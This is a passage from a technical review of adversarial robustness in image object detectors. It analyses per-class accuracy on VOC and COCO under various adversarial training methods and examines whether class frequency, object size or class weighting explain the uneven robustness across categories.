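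Other pre-training methods may look more robust than they are. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, built VOC detectors on frozen features from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise. One scored 36.5 under A_cls without any adversarial training, but this isn't directly comparable with the 32.2 from Li and colleagues' recipe because Yagoda and colleagues used AARD's milder attack settings. After adversarial training, another of their detectors scored 57.2 under A_cls and 57.0 on clean images, which suggests that the attack failed to find damaging perturbations. In their classification tests, one model's accuracy was 49% under 20-step PGD but 5% under AutoAttack.

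### Training on several kinds of attack

Training against one attack can leave a detector exposed to others. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) compares training sets made with different attacks by further training two COCO-trained detectors, the single-pass YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, on attacked VOC images. One attack, OSFD, distorts the features inside the network and can make the detector miss objects, mislabel them or detect ones that aren't there. Another, EBAD, tries to make the detector mislabel objects. The table below uses EBAD with a budget of 50, which visibly distorts the image.

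| Further training on | YOLOv3 clean | YOLOv3 OSFD | YOLOv3 EBAD | Faster R-CNN clean | Faster R-CNN OSFD | Faster R-CNN EBAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 30.2 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 | 74.5 | 67.4 | 51.5 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 | 74.9 | 33.7 | 64.5 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 | 74.3 | 65.8 | 62.1 |

Replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD images raised the score under EBAD by about 11 points on both detectors and lowered the score under OSFD by less than 2. Winter and colleagues conclude that training on a mix of strong attacks with different aims produces more robust features than training on any single attack.

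The high scores probably reflect an easy test, though. Winter and colleagues seem to have reused images made to fool the original detectors, instead of generating new attacks against each trained detector. An attacker who knew the trained detector's weights, as in Li and colleagues' tests, would probably do much more damage. The experiment is therefore better evidence that mixing attacks helps than of how robust the resulting detectors are.

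Mixing perturbations can also help against physical attacks. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combined strong perturbations in small patches on each object with faint noise over the whole image, and also used a robust backbone and "free" training. Its Faster R-CNN reached an AP of 60.2 on people wearing patterns designed to hide them, 29.7 points above the best earlier defence. Training on patches alone gave poor protection against such patterns. But these tests cover only people, the most common category in COCO, so they don't show whether rarer categories gain as much.

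Robustness may not carry over fully from one category to another. *AdROD* (2026) tested two detectors on attacked stop signs, and the one adversarially trained on people did noticeably worse than the one adversarially trained on stop signs. *AdROD* attributes this to mismatches in both the category and the type of patch, so the category may not fully explain the gap. If every category relied on the same robust features, though, training on people should have protected stop signs almost as well.

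### Limiting how fast the output can change

Lébé and colleagues built robustness into the network itself, by limiting how much its output can change when the image changes. A network g has a Lipschitz constant of at most L if, for every image x and perturbation δ,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖δ‖

The double bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of squared values. If L is 1, a perturbation of length 5 can't move the output by more than 5. The constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. A ten-layer network can't enlarge a perturbation if each layer's constant is 1, but it could multiply the perturbation by up to 1,024 if each constant is 2.

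LipSSD is an SSD in which nearly all layers, except those that predict box positions, are rebuilt to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. This limit applies to all categories, and training requires no attacked images. On VOC, with perturbations of length up to 3, LipSSD raised the score under the A_cls attack from 1.8 to 16.6, but the clean score fell from 78.7 to 56.6. A looser version, SLipSSD, scored 7.4 under attack and 65.1 on clean images.

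Lébé and colleagues then combined the looser version with MTD and compared the combination with MTD on an ordinary SSD. They allowed perturbations of length 5. Spreading this evenly over an SSD input would change each pixel value by about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, though an attacker can concentrate the change in fewer pixels.

| Test | MTD, ordinary SSD | MTD, SLipSSD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 64.1 | 61.2 |
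| A_cls (used in training) | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| A_reg (used in training) | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 15.1 | 20.3 |
| Creating false objects | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| Making objects vanish | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| Mislabelling objects | 38.4 | 53.7 |

The paper's claimed gain of up to 15 points on unseen attacks comes from the mislabelling attack alone. Gains on the other three unseen attacks ranged from 1.6 to 5.2 points, and the constrained network did worse on both attacks used in training. A large gain against mislabelling could especially help similar-looking categories, such as cows and horses, but the mean scores can't show whether those categories benefited.

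A much simpler design choice, whether to use batch normalisation (a step that rescales features between layers), also had a large effect. An ordinary SSD trained with MTD scored 7.5 under A_cls with batch normalisation and 16.8 without it. The two models may also have used different optimisers, but the difference is far larger than any that Li and colleagues found between CWAT and vanilla training.

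Developers can't yet combine SLipSSD with a robust ImageNet backbone, because its constraints prevent it from loading ordinary pre-trained weights. Training a LipSSD also takes about twice as long as training an ordinary SSD. The loss of clean accuracy may depend on the dataset. On KITTI, a set of road scenes with three categories, SLipSSD scored 80.0 on clean images, compared with 79.8 for the ordinary SSD. Under A_cls with perturbations of length 1, SLipSSD scored 53.8 and the ordinary SSD scored 22.9.

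### What the comparison with CWAT leaves open

Li and colleagues compared CWAT with vanilla training only on VOC, where most images contain a single category and class weights therefore make little difference. Chen and colleagues found CWAT's clearest benefit on COCO, but Li and colleagues used only vanilla training there, so their experiments don't show whether that benefit would persist with smaller attack steps.

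The gaps between categories could also have changed on Faster R-CNN, even though the means tied at 32.2. The same problem affects the evidence for better features. A mean gain of 13 points could be 13 for every category, or 20 for the ten strongest and 6 for the ten weakest, which would widen the gap between the two groups by 14 points. Adversarial pre-training could also introduce its own imbalance, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog. On CIFAR-10, the general defence TRADES improved the worst class, so better features can help weak categories, but that doesn't show that they do so in detectors.

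Only AP for each category could settle this, and the main studies don't provide it. Li and colleagues break AP down by object size but not by category. Lébé and colleagues give only means, as do Yagoda and colleagues. Winter and colleagues add two other measures, but one merges all categories into a single class and the other pools all objects, so common categories count most. Li and colleagues have released their code and trained detectors, so other researchers could calculate some of the missing figures.

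## How uneven robustness is across VOC and COCO categories, and what predicts it

Chen and colleagues published robust AP for each of the 20 VOC categories. Their OWAT results show how uneven a detector's robustness is when training caps each box's loss but doesn't balance the classes. The robust scores below are from MTD's attack, with ten PGD steps and a budget of 8.

The object counts are Everingham and Winn's for VOC2007, which supplied 12,608 of the 40,058 training objects. The clean scores are from Liu and colleagues' original SSD, because Chen and colleagues give no clean AP by category. Estimated retention is OWAT's robust AP divided by the original SSD's clean AP.

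| Class | VOC2007 training objects | Clean AP, original SSD | Robust AP, undefended SSD | Robust AP, OWAT | Estimated retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,250 | 84.2 | 2.0 | 40.9 | 49% |
| Aeroplane | 306 | 75.5 | 1.0 | 38.3 | 51% |
| Horse | 362 | 85.3 | 0.7 | 36.9 | 43% |
| Bicycle | 353 | 80.2 | 2.4 | 35.4 | 44% |
| Dining table | 215 | 73.9 | 0.5 | 31.7 | 43% |
| Motorbike | 339 | 82.6 | 0.2 | 31.7 | 38% |
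| Person | 4,690 | 76.2 | 3.5 | 31.7 | 42% |
| Train | 297 | 83.4 | 1.8 | 31.5 | 38% |
| Bus | 229 | 83.0 | 2.3 | 29.2 | 35% |
| TV or monitor | 324 | 74.0 | 0.7 | 24.9 | 34% |
| Boat | 290 | 66.3 | 0.6 | 18.6 | 28% |
| Sofa | 248 | 76.0 | 0.1 | 15.5 | 20% |
| Cat | 376 | 86.1 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 17% |
| Sheep | 257 | 73.9 | 0.1 | 14.4 | 19% |
| Bird | 486 | 72.3 | 0.3 | 11.8 | 16% |
| Bottle | 505 | 47.6 | 3.7 | 10.1 | 21% |
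| Potted plant | 514 | 48.6 | 0.7 | 9.9 | 20% |
| Chair | 798 | 54.7 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 17% |
| Dog | 510 | 84.5 | 0.3 | 8.0 | 9% |
| Cow | 259 | 78.3 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 7% |
| Mean | | 74.3 | 1.1 | 22.5 | 30% |

### The size of the gaps

OWAT's robust AP ranges from 5.4 for cows to 40.9 for cars, with a standard deviation of 11.5. Few classes score close to the mean of 22.5. Ten classes score 24.9 or more and average 33.2, while the other ten score 18.6 or less and average 11.8.

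The undefended detector's scores under this attack are much more even, but only because it fails on every class. Its best class is bottle, at 3.7. Adversarial training raised the score of every class but widened the gaps between them, adding 38.9 points for cars and 5.4 for cows.

In points, the spread of OWAT's scores under attack is no wider than that of the original SSD's clean scores, which have a standard deviation of 11.3. Relative to the mean, though, OWAT's spread is more than three times as large. OWAT scores 7.6 times as high on cars as on cows, while the original SSD's best clean score is 1.8 times its worst. The ranking also changes under attack, where cats and dogs fall in the weaker half of the 20 classes despite having the highest and third-highest clean AP.

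The choice of attack shifts some classes' scores by almost 10 points. Under the class-wise attack, OWAT's score drops from 31.7 to 22.0 for dining tables and from 36.9 to 27.7 for horses, while it rises slightly for cars, to 42.5, and for cows, to 5.8. But the same ten classes stay in the upper half. All these attacks use large steps, a setting that later work found too mild. A stronger attack would probably lower the scores, but this table doesn't show whether it would lower them evenly.

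The lowest AP scores are easy to misread because VOC2007's scoring code averages precision at eleven levels of recall, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, rather than measuring the whole area under the precision-recall curve. At each level, it uses the best precision the detector reaches at that recall or higher. If the most confident detection in a class is correct, precision at zero recall is 100%, so the class scores at least 100/11, or about 9.1, even if the detector finds nothing else.

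Chen and colleagues appear to have used this rule. Of the undefended detector's 60 class scores across three attacks, 57 are 3.7 or lower and the other three are 9.1, 9.2 and 9.2. OWAT's scores for bottles, potted plants and chairs, all between 9.5 and 10.1, may therefore mean it found almost none of them. A score below 9.1 limits how precise the detector can be. Cows score 5.4, so the best precision is at most 5.4 × 11 = 59%, and at least four in ten of the detector's "cows" would be false at any confidence cut-off.

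### Frequency

More common classes are not consistently more robust in VOC, although they should be if they dominated training. People, the most common class in VOC2007 with 4,690 objects, and dining tables, the rarest with 215, both have a robust AP of 31.7. Chairs are the third most common class but the third least robust. Aeroplanes are the second most robust class, although they are less common than most.

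The rank correlation between the classes' object counts and OWAT's robust AP is −0.08, where 1 means the two orderings match, −1 means one reverses the other, and about 0 means they are unrelated. With only 20 classes, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4, so frequency may be a minor cause of the gaps but is not the main one.

The rank correlation between object counts and clean AP is almost exactly zero, so common classes don't tend to be harder. Greater difficulty therefore isn't cancelling out a robustness benefit from frequency.

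Chen and colleagues were worried about the number of matched default boxes in the same image, which object counts measure imperfectly. Small objects match fewer boxes, so bottles may be common in the dataset and still contribute little to the loss. Counting matched boxes per class would be a fairer test, and it would require only the VOC data and an SSD detector.

The table allows a rough check on whether the largest class dominates others in the same image. People make up a third of all training objects, so if they dominated, the classes that often share an image with them should score lowest. Horses, bicycles and motorbikes often have riders, yet all three score above 31, while cats, sheep and birds, which appear without people much more often, score below 15. This is the opposite of what domination would produce, perhaps because a rider helps the detector recognise the animal or vehicle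 underneath.

### Difficulty on clean images

Some classes may have low robust AP because detectors perform poorly on them even without an attack. This fits bottles, potted plants and chairs, which are the three hardest classes for the original SSD and among the five weakest for OWAT. Across all 20 classes, however, the rank correlation between clean and robust AP is only 0.38, slightly too low to distinguish from chance.

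The animals are what weaken it. Everingham and Winn list the classes in four groups, which amount to people, animals, vehicles and indoor objects:

| Group | Number of classes | Mean clean AP, original SSD | Mean robust AP, OWAT | Estimated retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 76.2 | 31.7 | 42% |
| Vehicles | 7 | 79.3 | 32.2 | 41% |
| Animals | 6 | 80.1 | 15.2 | 19% |
| Indoor objects | 6 | 62.5 | 16.9 | 27% |

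Animals and vehicles are about equally easy to detect in clean images, but vehicles are twice as robust. Without the six animals, the rank correlation between clean and robust AP rises to 0.69. Clean AP therefore predicts robust AP fairly well for people, vehicles and indoor objects, but poorly for animals. The 0.69 is probably too high, because dropping the classes that weaken a correlation will always improve it. These four groups account for 47% of the variance in robust AP, compared with about 16% for four groups drawn at random.

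The estimated retention figures have a serious limitation because they compare scores from two different detectors. The original SSD, which had no adversarial training, has a clean mean AP of 74.3, whereas OWAT's is 51.8. Estimated retention therefore combines the clean AP lost in adversarial training with the AP lost to the attack. Under attack, OWAT's mean AP is 43% of its own clean mean but only 30% of the original SSD's. The loss of clean AP may also differ between categories, since on CIFAR-10 adversarial training raised clean error about five times as much for cats as for cars.

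For cows to reach the average retention of 43%, their clean AP would have to fall from 78 with the original SSD to about 12 with OWAT. For dogs, it would have to fall from 85 to 18. Drops that large are hard to believe when the mean fell by less than a third. For bottles, it would have to fall from 48 to 23, which is a large drop but conceivable. So once difficulty is taken into account, cows and dogs are almost certainly more fragile than the average class, but bottles may not be.

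### Similar animals and similar vehicles

Five of the six animals score below 15, and the obvious explanation is that they look alike. On CIFAR-10, cats are hard to defend against attacks largely because they look like other animals. Liu and colleagues found that even without an attack, the original SSD confused similar categories, especially animals, more often than an older two-stage detector did. They attributed this partly to SSD predicting several categories from the same locations.

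The limit on precision for cows fits this too. Even the detector's most confident "cow" detections are often false, so it is reporting cows where there are none as well as missing real ones. Sheep and horses are likely sources of these false detections, but so is background, and Chen and colleagues don't report what the false detections were.

Horses are the exception by a wide margin. They resemble cows at least as much as dogs do and have only about 100 more training objects in VOC2007 than cows have, yet they score 36.9 while cows score 5.4. This is possibly because the attacked detector tends to label any unclear four-legged animal a horse. Cows would then lose nearly all their AP, because the detector would no longer report them as cows. Horses would lose some precision, but with 362 horses and 259 cows, a detector that labelled every one of them "horse" would still be right 58% of the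 time. Similarity could therefore weaken cows without weakening horses equally. Counting the labels the detector gave to attacked cows would show whether this happens.

Vehicles are harder to explain this way. Bicycles look like motorbikes, and buses look like trains and large cars, but all five classes score between 29 and 41, so resembling another class is evidently not enough to make a class fragile. Unlike animals, vehicles have rigid bodies, which may give the detector outlines that a small perturbation can't easily disturb, whereas a cat can be curled up, stretched out or half hidden in a blanket. This is speculation, and horses are a counterexample because their bodies aren't rigid.

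Backgrounds don't explain the pattern any better. Tian and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 cats were easier to defend when the background was plain white, and aeroplanes, usually photographed against the sky, have the highest estimated retention in the table. But birds and boats also tend to appear against sky or water, and their estimates are 11.8 and 18.6.

### Object size

Chen and colleagues observe that attacks sometimes fail on categories such as bicycle and car, two of the robust classes. They note that these categories mostly appear as large objects, and that SSD's limitations in detecting at large scales may explain the failures.

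Their table provides little evidence for this. They may mean the undefended detector's failures on bicycles under the object-wise attack and cars under the class-wise attack, which both scored 9.2. Under the eleven-level rule, each score could come from one correct detection. Potted plants, which are not usually large, scored a similar 9.1. The proposed reason is also odd, since Liu and colleagues found that SSD does much worse on small objects than on large ones.

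Size also doesn't explain the weakest VOC classes. Cats, dogs and sofas all score below 16, though they often fill much of the photograph and images that contain them have only 1.1 to 1.2 of each on average. Size could explain the results for bottles and potted plants, but the difficulty of detecting them in clean images also explains those results.

The evidence from COCO is much better. The main studies of adversarially trained detectors contain no full table of AP for COCO's 80 categories, but Li and colleagues break AP down by object size. In COCO, small objects cover up to 32 × 32 pixels and large objects cover more than 96 × 96. The scores below use COCO's main AP and are for detectors with a robust backbone and a budget of 4.

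| Detector | Object size | Clean AP | AP under A_cls | Retention | AP under A_reg | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Small | 15.0 | 5.6 | 37% | 9.7 | 65% |
| Faster R-CNN | Medium | 32.4 | 14.9 | 46% | 21.3 | 66% |
| Faster R-CNN | Large | 40.7 | 22.2 | 55% | 27.7 | 68% |
| FCOS | Small | 16.4 | 6.4 | 39% | 14.0 | 85% |
| FCOS | Medium | 33.2 | 16.0 | 48% | 29.9 | 90% |
| FCOS | Large | 40.8 | 22.4 | 55% | 36.4 | 89% |
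| DN-DETR | Small | 12.5 | 5.3 | 42% | 8.2 | 66% |
| DN-DETR | Medium | 34.1 | 17.7 | 52% | 25.7 | 75% |
| DN-DETR | Large | 49.6 | 26.7 | 54% | 41.9 | 84% |

Li and colleagues conclude that robustness at each object size depends on clean accuracy at that size. Clean accuracy does predict the order of the sizes, but it doesn't fully explain the gaps between them, because under A_cls all three detectors keep a larger share of their clean AP as object size increases. Faster R-CNN's clean AP is 2.7 times as high on large objects as on small ones, and under attack the ratio grows to 4.0.

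The extra loss for small objects depends on the attack. When the attacker targets the boxes, Faster R-CNN retains about two thirds of its AP at every size, and FCOS shows only a small difference between sizes. Small objects therefore seem to lose more mainly because they become harder to recognise, perhaps because they have fewer pixels to rely on once the attack has distorted some. Li and colleagues suggest that detector components meant to help with small objects, such as features at several scales, stop working properly under a strong attack. They propose adversarial training aimed at small objects.

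These figures also suggest that better shared features raise AP more for large objects than for small ones, but raise retention about equally. Replacing an ordinary backbone with a robust one raised Faster R-CNN's AP under A_cls from 4.1 to 5.6 on small objects and from 15.5 to 22.2 on large ones, widening the gap from 11.4 to 16.6 points. Retention rose by about 6 percentage points for both, from 31% to 37% on small objects and from 49% to 55% on large ones. The robust backbone therefore helped small objects roughly in proportion to how well the detector could detect them in the first place. Categories whose objects usually appear small are likely to gain from a robust backbone, but not enough to catch up with the others.

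### Detectors without adversarial training

Studies of undefended detectors cover more categories, but an attack that makes detection fail almost completely leaves few differences between categories to measure. *Category-wise Attack* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) attacks CenterNet, which has no default boxes and instead produces a map for each category showing where its objects are centred. The dense version of the attack computes a separate gradient for each category in the image, scales each gradient so that its largest entry has size 1, and adds them. This gives the categories comparable weight, much as CWA does.

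On VOC, the attack cut mean AP from 67 to 7 with one backbone and from 77 to 5 with another. Liao and colleagues report that AP fell by roughly the same percentage in every category. With so little AP left, the percentage drops would look similar even if some categories were much more robust than others. If one category kept 4% of its AP and another kept 12%, the drops would be 96% and 88%, although the second category kept three times as much. The results for Chen and colleagues' undefended detector have the same problem. On COCO, Liao and colleagues found that small objects were more vulnerable than large ones. They suggest this is because a large object has more key points on the map, all of which the attack has to suppress.

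A study of driving scenes comes closest to supporting frequency as a cause. In Teli and Oh (2021), in *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, the target was an undefended Faster R-CNN trained on COCO. For each of five categories, they built one perturbation meant to hide that category in any image, and used only images in which the detector had found at least one such object beforehand. As they allowed larger perturbations, the categories held out in the following order:

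| Category | Resilience rank | COCO training samples |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 64,115 |
| Car | 2 | 12,251 |
| Traffic light | 3 | 4,139 |
| Truck | 4 | 6,127 |
| Stop sign | 5 | 1,734 |

This ranking follows the order of the training counts, except that trucks and traffic lights swap places. Five categories in random order would match the counts this closely about 4% of the time. Teli and Oh leave the reasons for the ranking to future work.

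However, their measures favour common categories. The first is the share of images in which the detector still finds at least one object of the category. Suppose the attack hides each object independently with a probability of 80%. The detector still finds a lone stop sign in 20% of images, but it finds at least one person in 67% of images containing five people, even though each person is as easy to hide as the stop sign. The second measure, the average number of objects still detected per image, has a similar bias. The ranking of categories is also unstable. When Teli and Oh varied the number of rounds used to build the perturbation instead of its size, stop signs moved from last place to second on the first measure.

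The most recent and broadest evidence concerns image noise rather than adversarial attacks. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested 45 versions of six open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever categories a user names in text. They degraded the images with pixelation, motion blur and simulated air turbulence, and measured robustness as the noisy score divided by the clean score, the same calculation as retention.

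For one of these detectors, GLIP-T, robustness to pixelation across COCO categories had a correlation of 0.52 with the average size of a category's objects and about 0.02 with how often the category appears. On ODinW-13, a collection of 13 smaller datasets, the correlations were 0.45 and about 0.02. Parking meters, stop signs and toilets were the most robust COCO categories. Pathak and colleagues suggest that some categories do well because their objects usually appear alone. Across COCO as a whole, the detectors were very robust on images with only one or two objects, but their robustness fell above three objects and levelled off at around ten. Overlap between objects made almost no difference.

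OWAT's scores on VOC show this crowding effect only weakly, if at all. The rank correlation between a class's robust AP and its average number of objects per image is −0.25. The classes that tend to appear in groups include some with low robust AP, such as sheep, potted plants and bottles, and some with high robust AP, such as people and cars.

The correlation with size comes partly from the noise used. At the severity used for the category comparison, pixelation shrinks the image to an eighth of its width and height and then enlarges it again. An object 32 pixels wide keeps only 4 pixels of real information across its width, while one 200 pixels wide keeps 25. An attacker with a pixel budget doesn't erase detail in this way. Robustness also depends on the type of disturbance. Stop signs, for example, are among the most robust categories under pixelation and the least robust to the largest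 of Teli and Oh's perturbations. Even for pixelation, size accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between categories (a correlation of 0.52).

The near-zero correlation with frequency is also weaker evidence against class imbalance than it seems. GLIP-T learned mainly from other datasets, and Pathak and colleagues tested it on COCO without further training, so a category's frequency in COCO is a poor guide to how many examples GLIP-T had seen. A direct test would take an adversarially trained detector and compare its robustness on each of the 80 COCO categories with that category's count in the detector's training data. The VOC table allows this comparison for OWAT, but only for the VOC categories.

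## Whether class weighting closes the gaps in detectors

OWAT's robustness on each VOC category was almost unrelated to how common the category was, which makes it less likely that weighting the classes would even out robustness. Chen and colleagues nonetheless concluded that class-wise training improves robustness "effectively and evenly" for all object classes, compared with earlier defences. As evidence, they list the AP of each VOC category for an undefended SSD, an OWAT detector and a CWAT detector under three attacks.

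CWAT beat the undefended SSD on every class under every attack, but by uneven margins. Under MTD's attack, the improvement ranged from 6.4 points for bottles to 39.1 for cars. The table has no figures for a detector trained with MTD, so it can't show whether CWAT is more even than that earlier defence. The most useful comparison is again with OWAT, which doesn't weight the classes.

### CWAT and OWAT class by class

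Chen and colleagues give the AP of each class and the mean. The other figures below are new calculations from their table.

| Attack | Training | Mean | Standard deviation | Cow (lowest) | Car (highest) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTD's | OWAT | 22.5 | 11.5 | 5.4 | 40.9 | 35.5 |
| MTD's | CWAT | 22.0 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 41.1 | 32.2 |
| Object-wise | OWAT | 22.9 | 11.7 | 5.0 | 42.3 | 37.3 |
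| Object-wise | CWAT | 22.4 | 10.7 | 6.9 | 42.9 | 36.0 |
| Class-wise | OWAT | 20.3 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 42.5 | 36.7 |
| Class-wise | CWAT | 19.9 | 10.8 | 3.3 | 43.5 | 40.2 |

Under MTD's attack and the object-wise attack, CWAT's accuracy is somewhat more even across classes than OWAT's, and it is higher on cows, the worst class. Under the class-wise attack, CWAT has the same standard deviation as OWAT but a wider range and lower accuracy on cows. CWAT's mean is about half a point lower than OWAT's under all three attacks.

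The next table shows how many points CWAT gains or loses relative to OWAT in each class, ordered from OWAT's most robust class to its least robust under MTD's attack.

| Class | MTD's attack | Object-wise attack | Class-wise attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | +0.2 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
| Aeroplane | −2.9 | +0.3 | −1.2 |
| Horse | −3.3 | −4.4 | +0.7 |
| Bicycle | −2.0 | −2.5 | −1.9 |
| Dining table | −2.9 | −2.7 | −1.3 |
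| Motorbike | −1.6 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| Person | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Train | −6.4 | −5.9 | −1.1 |
| Bus | +0.6 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| TV or monitor | +0.4 | +1.3 | −0.6 |
| Boat | −2.1 | −1.3 | −1.0 |
| Sofa | +0.1 | −1.4 | +0.8 |
| Cat | −0.2 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| Sheep | +2.9 | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| Bird | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| Bottle | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Potted plant | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Chair | +1.4 | +1.2 | 0.0 |
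| Dog | +3.6 | +4.2 | +2.2 |
| Cow | +3.5 | +1.9 | −2.5 |
| Classes that gain, lose, tie | 8, 11, 1 | 9, 11, 0 | 7, 12, 1 |

More classes lose than gain under each attack. Only dogs and cars gain under all three, while seven classes lose under all three.

### Lifting weak classes or lowering strong ones

Narrowing the gap between classes makes a detector safer only if the weak classes improve, but most of CWAT's narrowing comes from the strong classes getting worse. Under MTD's attack, CWAT scored an average of 1.8 points lower than OWAT on the ten classes where OWAT was strongest, and 0.8 points higher on the other ten. The gap between the two halves shrank from 21.4 points to 18.8, and about 70% of that came from the stronger half's losses. Under the object-wise attack, the stronger half lost 1.5 points and the weaker half gained 0.4.

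Even the gains in the weaker half are concentrated in a few classes. Dogs and cows together gained 7.1 points under MTD's attack, nearly all of the half's net gain of 7.7. Sheep and chairs also improved, but losses on boats and birds offset most of that improvement. Bottles and potted plants, two of the five weakest classes, barely changed. In the stronger half, trains lost 6.4 points, and horses, aeroplanes and dining tables lost about 3 each. Over all 20 classes, CWAT lost 1.8 points for every point it gained. Benz and colleagues saw similar losses when they reweighted the classes of an image classifier.

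The changes also don't fit the theory that common classes crowd out rare ones, which implies that class weights should help rare classes most. The ten classes with the fewest objects in VOC2007 lost an average of 0.8 points under MTD's attack, 0.9 under the object-wise attack and 1.1 under the class-wise attack, while the ten most common lost 0.2, lost 0.2 and gained 0.2. The person class, which should have lost the most influence, stayed within half a point of its OWAT score under all three attacks. The differences between the two groups are small enough to be chance, but they give no sign that rare classes benefited.

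However, CWAT balances matched boxes rather than objects. A dining table may match more default boxes than the chairs around it, even though VOC has far more chairs. Class weights would then shift the attack from the table to the chairs, and adversarial training should make chairs more robust. Chairs did become more robust under MTD's attack and the object-wise attack, while tables became less robust.

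### Why the answer depends on the attack

MTD's attack and the object-wise attack don't balance the classes, so a class can score well partly because the attack focused on something else in the image. The class-wise attack reduces this effect. When it replaced the object-wise attack, OWAT's score fell by 9.6 points on horses and 6.2 on trains. CWAT, which had trained against the class-wise attack, lost only 4.5 and 1.4. OWAT's lead therefore shrank from 5.9 points to 1.1 on trains and disappeared on horses.

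CWAT's advantage on the weak animal classes shrank too. When the attacker balanced the classes, its score fell from 12.5 to 9.3 for dogs and from 6.9 to 3.3 for cows. OWAT lost only about a point on dogs and gained slightly on cows. The narrowing seen under the object-wise attack therefore disappeared among both the strong and the weak classes.

This explanation does not fit the results for trains and cats well. The object-wise and class-wise attacks should coincide on images with a single class, apart from the effect of background boxes. Trains and cats often appear without other classes, yet OWAT lost 6.2 points on both when the attack changed. Either the images with several classes had an unusually large effect on these results, or the two attacks treated background boxes differently.

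In *Supplemental Materials for Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, Chen and colleagues also use "evenly" to describe the attack itself, and their example images show the class-wise attack disrupting more of the objects. An attack that affects every object does not necessarily produce a detector that defends every class equally well. For example, the attack can weight dogs and cars equally while the network learns to resist it only for cars.

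A real attacker can choose the most damaging method for the object they want to hide, so a stricter test takes each class's lowest score across the three attacks. On this test, class weights barely make robustness more even, and they leave the weakest class more exposed. From OWAT to CWAT, the standard deviation across classes falls only from 10.8 to 10.5, and the mean falls from 20.0 to 19.7. Cow is still the worst class, and its score drops from 5.0 to 3.3.

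### How much a single training run can show

Chen and colleagues report one training run of each method, but two runs of the same method give different results because the network starts from different random numbers and processes the images in a different order. This variation matters more for single classes than for averages. *Order Matters* (2026) trained four detectors three times each on clean COCO images, and each detector's mean AP had a standard deviation of only 0.06 to 0.15 points.

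Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, measured how much each class's AP varied between runs. Five runs of one small detector on six grape diseases had a mean AP50 of 82.5, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, or 0.8% of the mean. For single classes, the standard deviation was between 1.0% and 5.6% of the class's AP. The class that varied most had the fewest test objects, 117, and its best and worst runs differed by 15.5%. Three runs could also understate the variation. AP on medium-sized objects had a standard deviation of 0.3 points over the first three runs and 2.5 over all five.

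If the AP for trains in VOC had a standard deviation of 5.6% of its value between runs, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. CWAT's loss of 6.4 points on trains would be 2.6 standard deviations, and chance would produce a change that large in at least one of 20 classes about one time in five. The grape study is only a rough guide because it used clean images and a much smaller dataset, and adversarial training could easily be noisier.

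The scores for cows and dogs are fragile for another reason. VOC2007 averages precision over eleven levels of recall, so a rise of 39 percentage points at one level adds 3.5 points to AP. At the lowest level, a few confident detections can decide the precision. The gain on cows could therefore come from a handful of false detections dropping down the ranking, while the detector finds hardly any more cows.

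The overall narrowing is harder to dismiss as chance than the change in any one class. If each class fluctuated randomly, independently and by a similar amount, the standard deviation across classes would change as much as it did under MTD's attack only about 1% of the time, and as much as under the object-wise attack about 5% of the time. But classes probably don't vary independently. Cows, dogs and sheep all improved under both attacks, and a single chance difference in how one network represents four-legged animals could have caused all three improvements. All three attacks were also tested on the same two detectors, so the partial agreement between their results doesn't replace a second training run.

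### Why COCO's higher mean doesn't settle the question

CWAT's strongest result is on COCO, where its mean AP under A_cls was 14.2, compared with 10.0 for OWAT. That 4.2-point difference is too large for run-to-run variation of the size seen in *Order Matters* to explain. But Chen and colleagues publish no COCO results by category, so we can't tell whether the gain narrowed or widened the gaps between categories.

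Suppose that OWAT scored 16 on half of COCO's 80 categories and 4 on the other half, which gives the observed mean of 10. All four of these outcomes would give CWAT a mean of 14.2:

| Who gains | Stronger 40 categories | Weaker 40 categories | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change (OWAT) | 16.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Every category, by the same number of points | 20.2 | 8.2 | 12.0 |
| Every category, by the same proportion | 22.7 | 5.7 | 17.0 |
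| Only the weaker categories | 16.0 | 12.4 | 3.6 |
| Only the stronger categories | 24.4 | 4.0 | 20.4 |

A proportional gain would be unsurprising if CWAT simply trained a better detector, because every category would benefit while the gap in points grew. CWAT's clean score on COCO was also 2.6 points higher than OWAT's, which fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues interpret the higher mean as confirmation that CWAT balances the class losses. The higher mean is consistent with that interpretation but doesn't test it. The VOC results show that the mean and the spread can change separately, since CWAT's mean fell there while its scores became more even under two of the attacks.

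The missing figures would take little work to produce from a saved detector, because COCO's scoring software calculates AP for each category before averaging.

### Later detector studies

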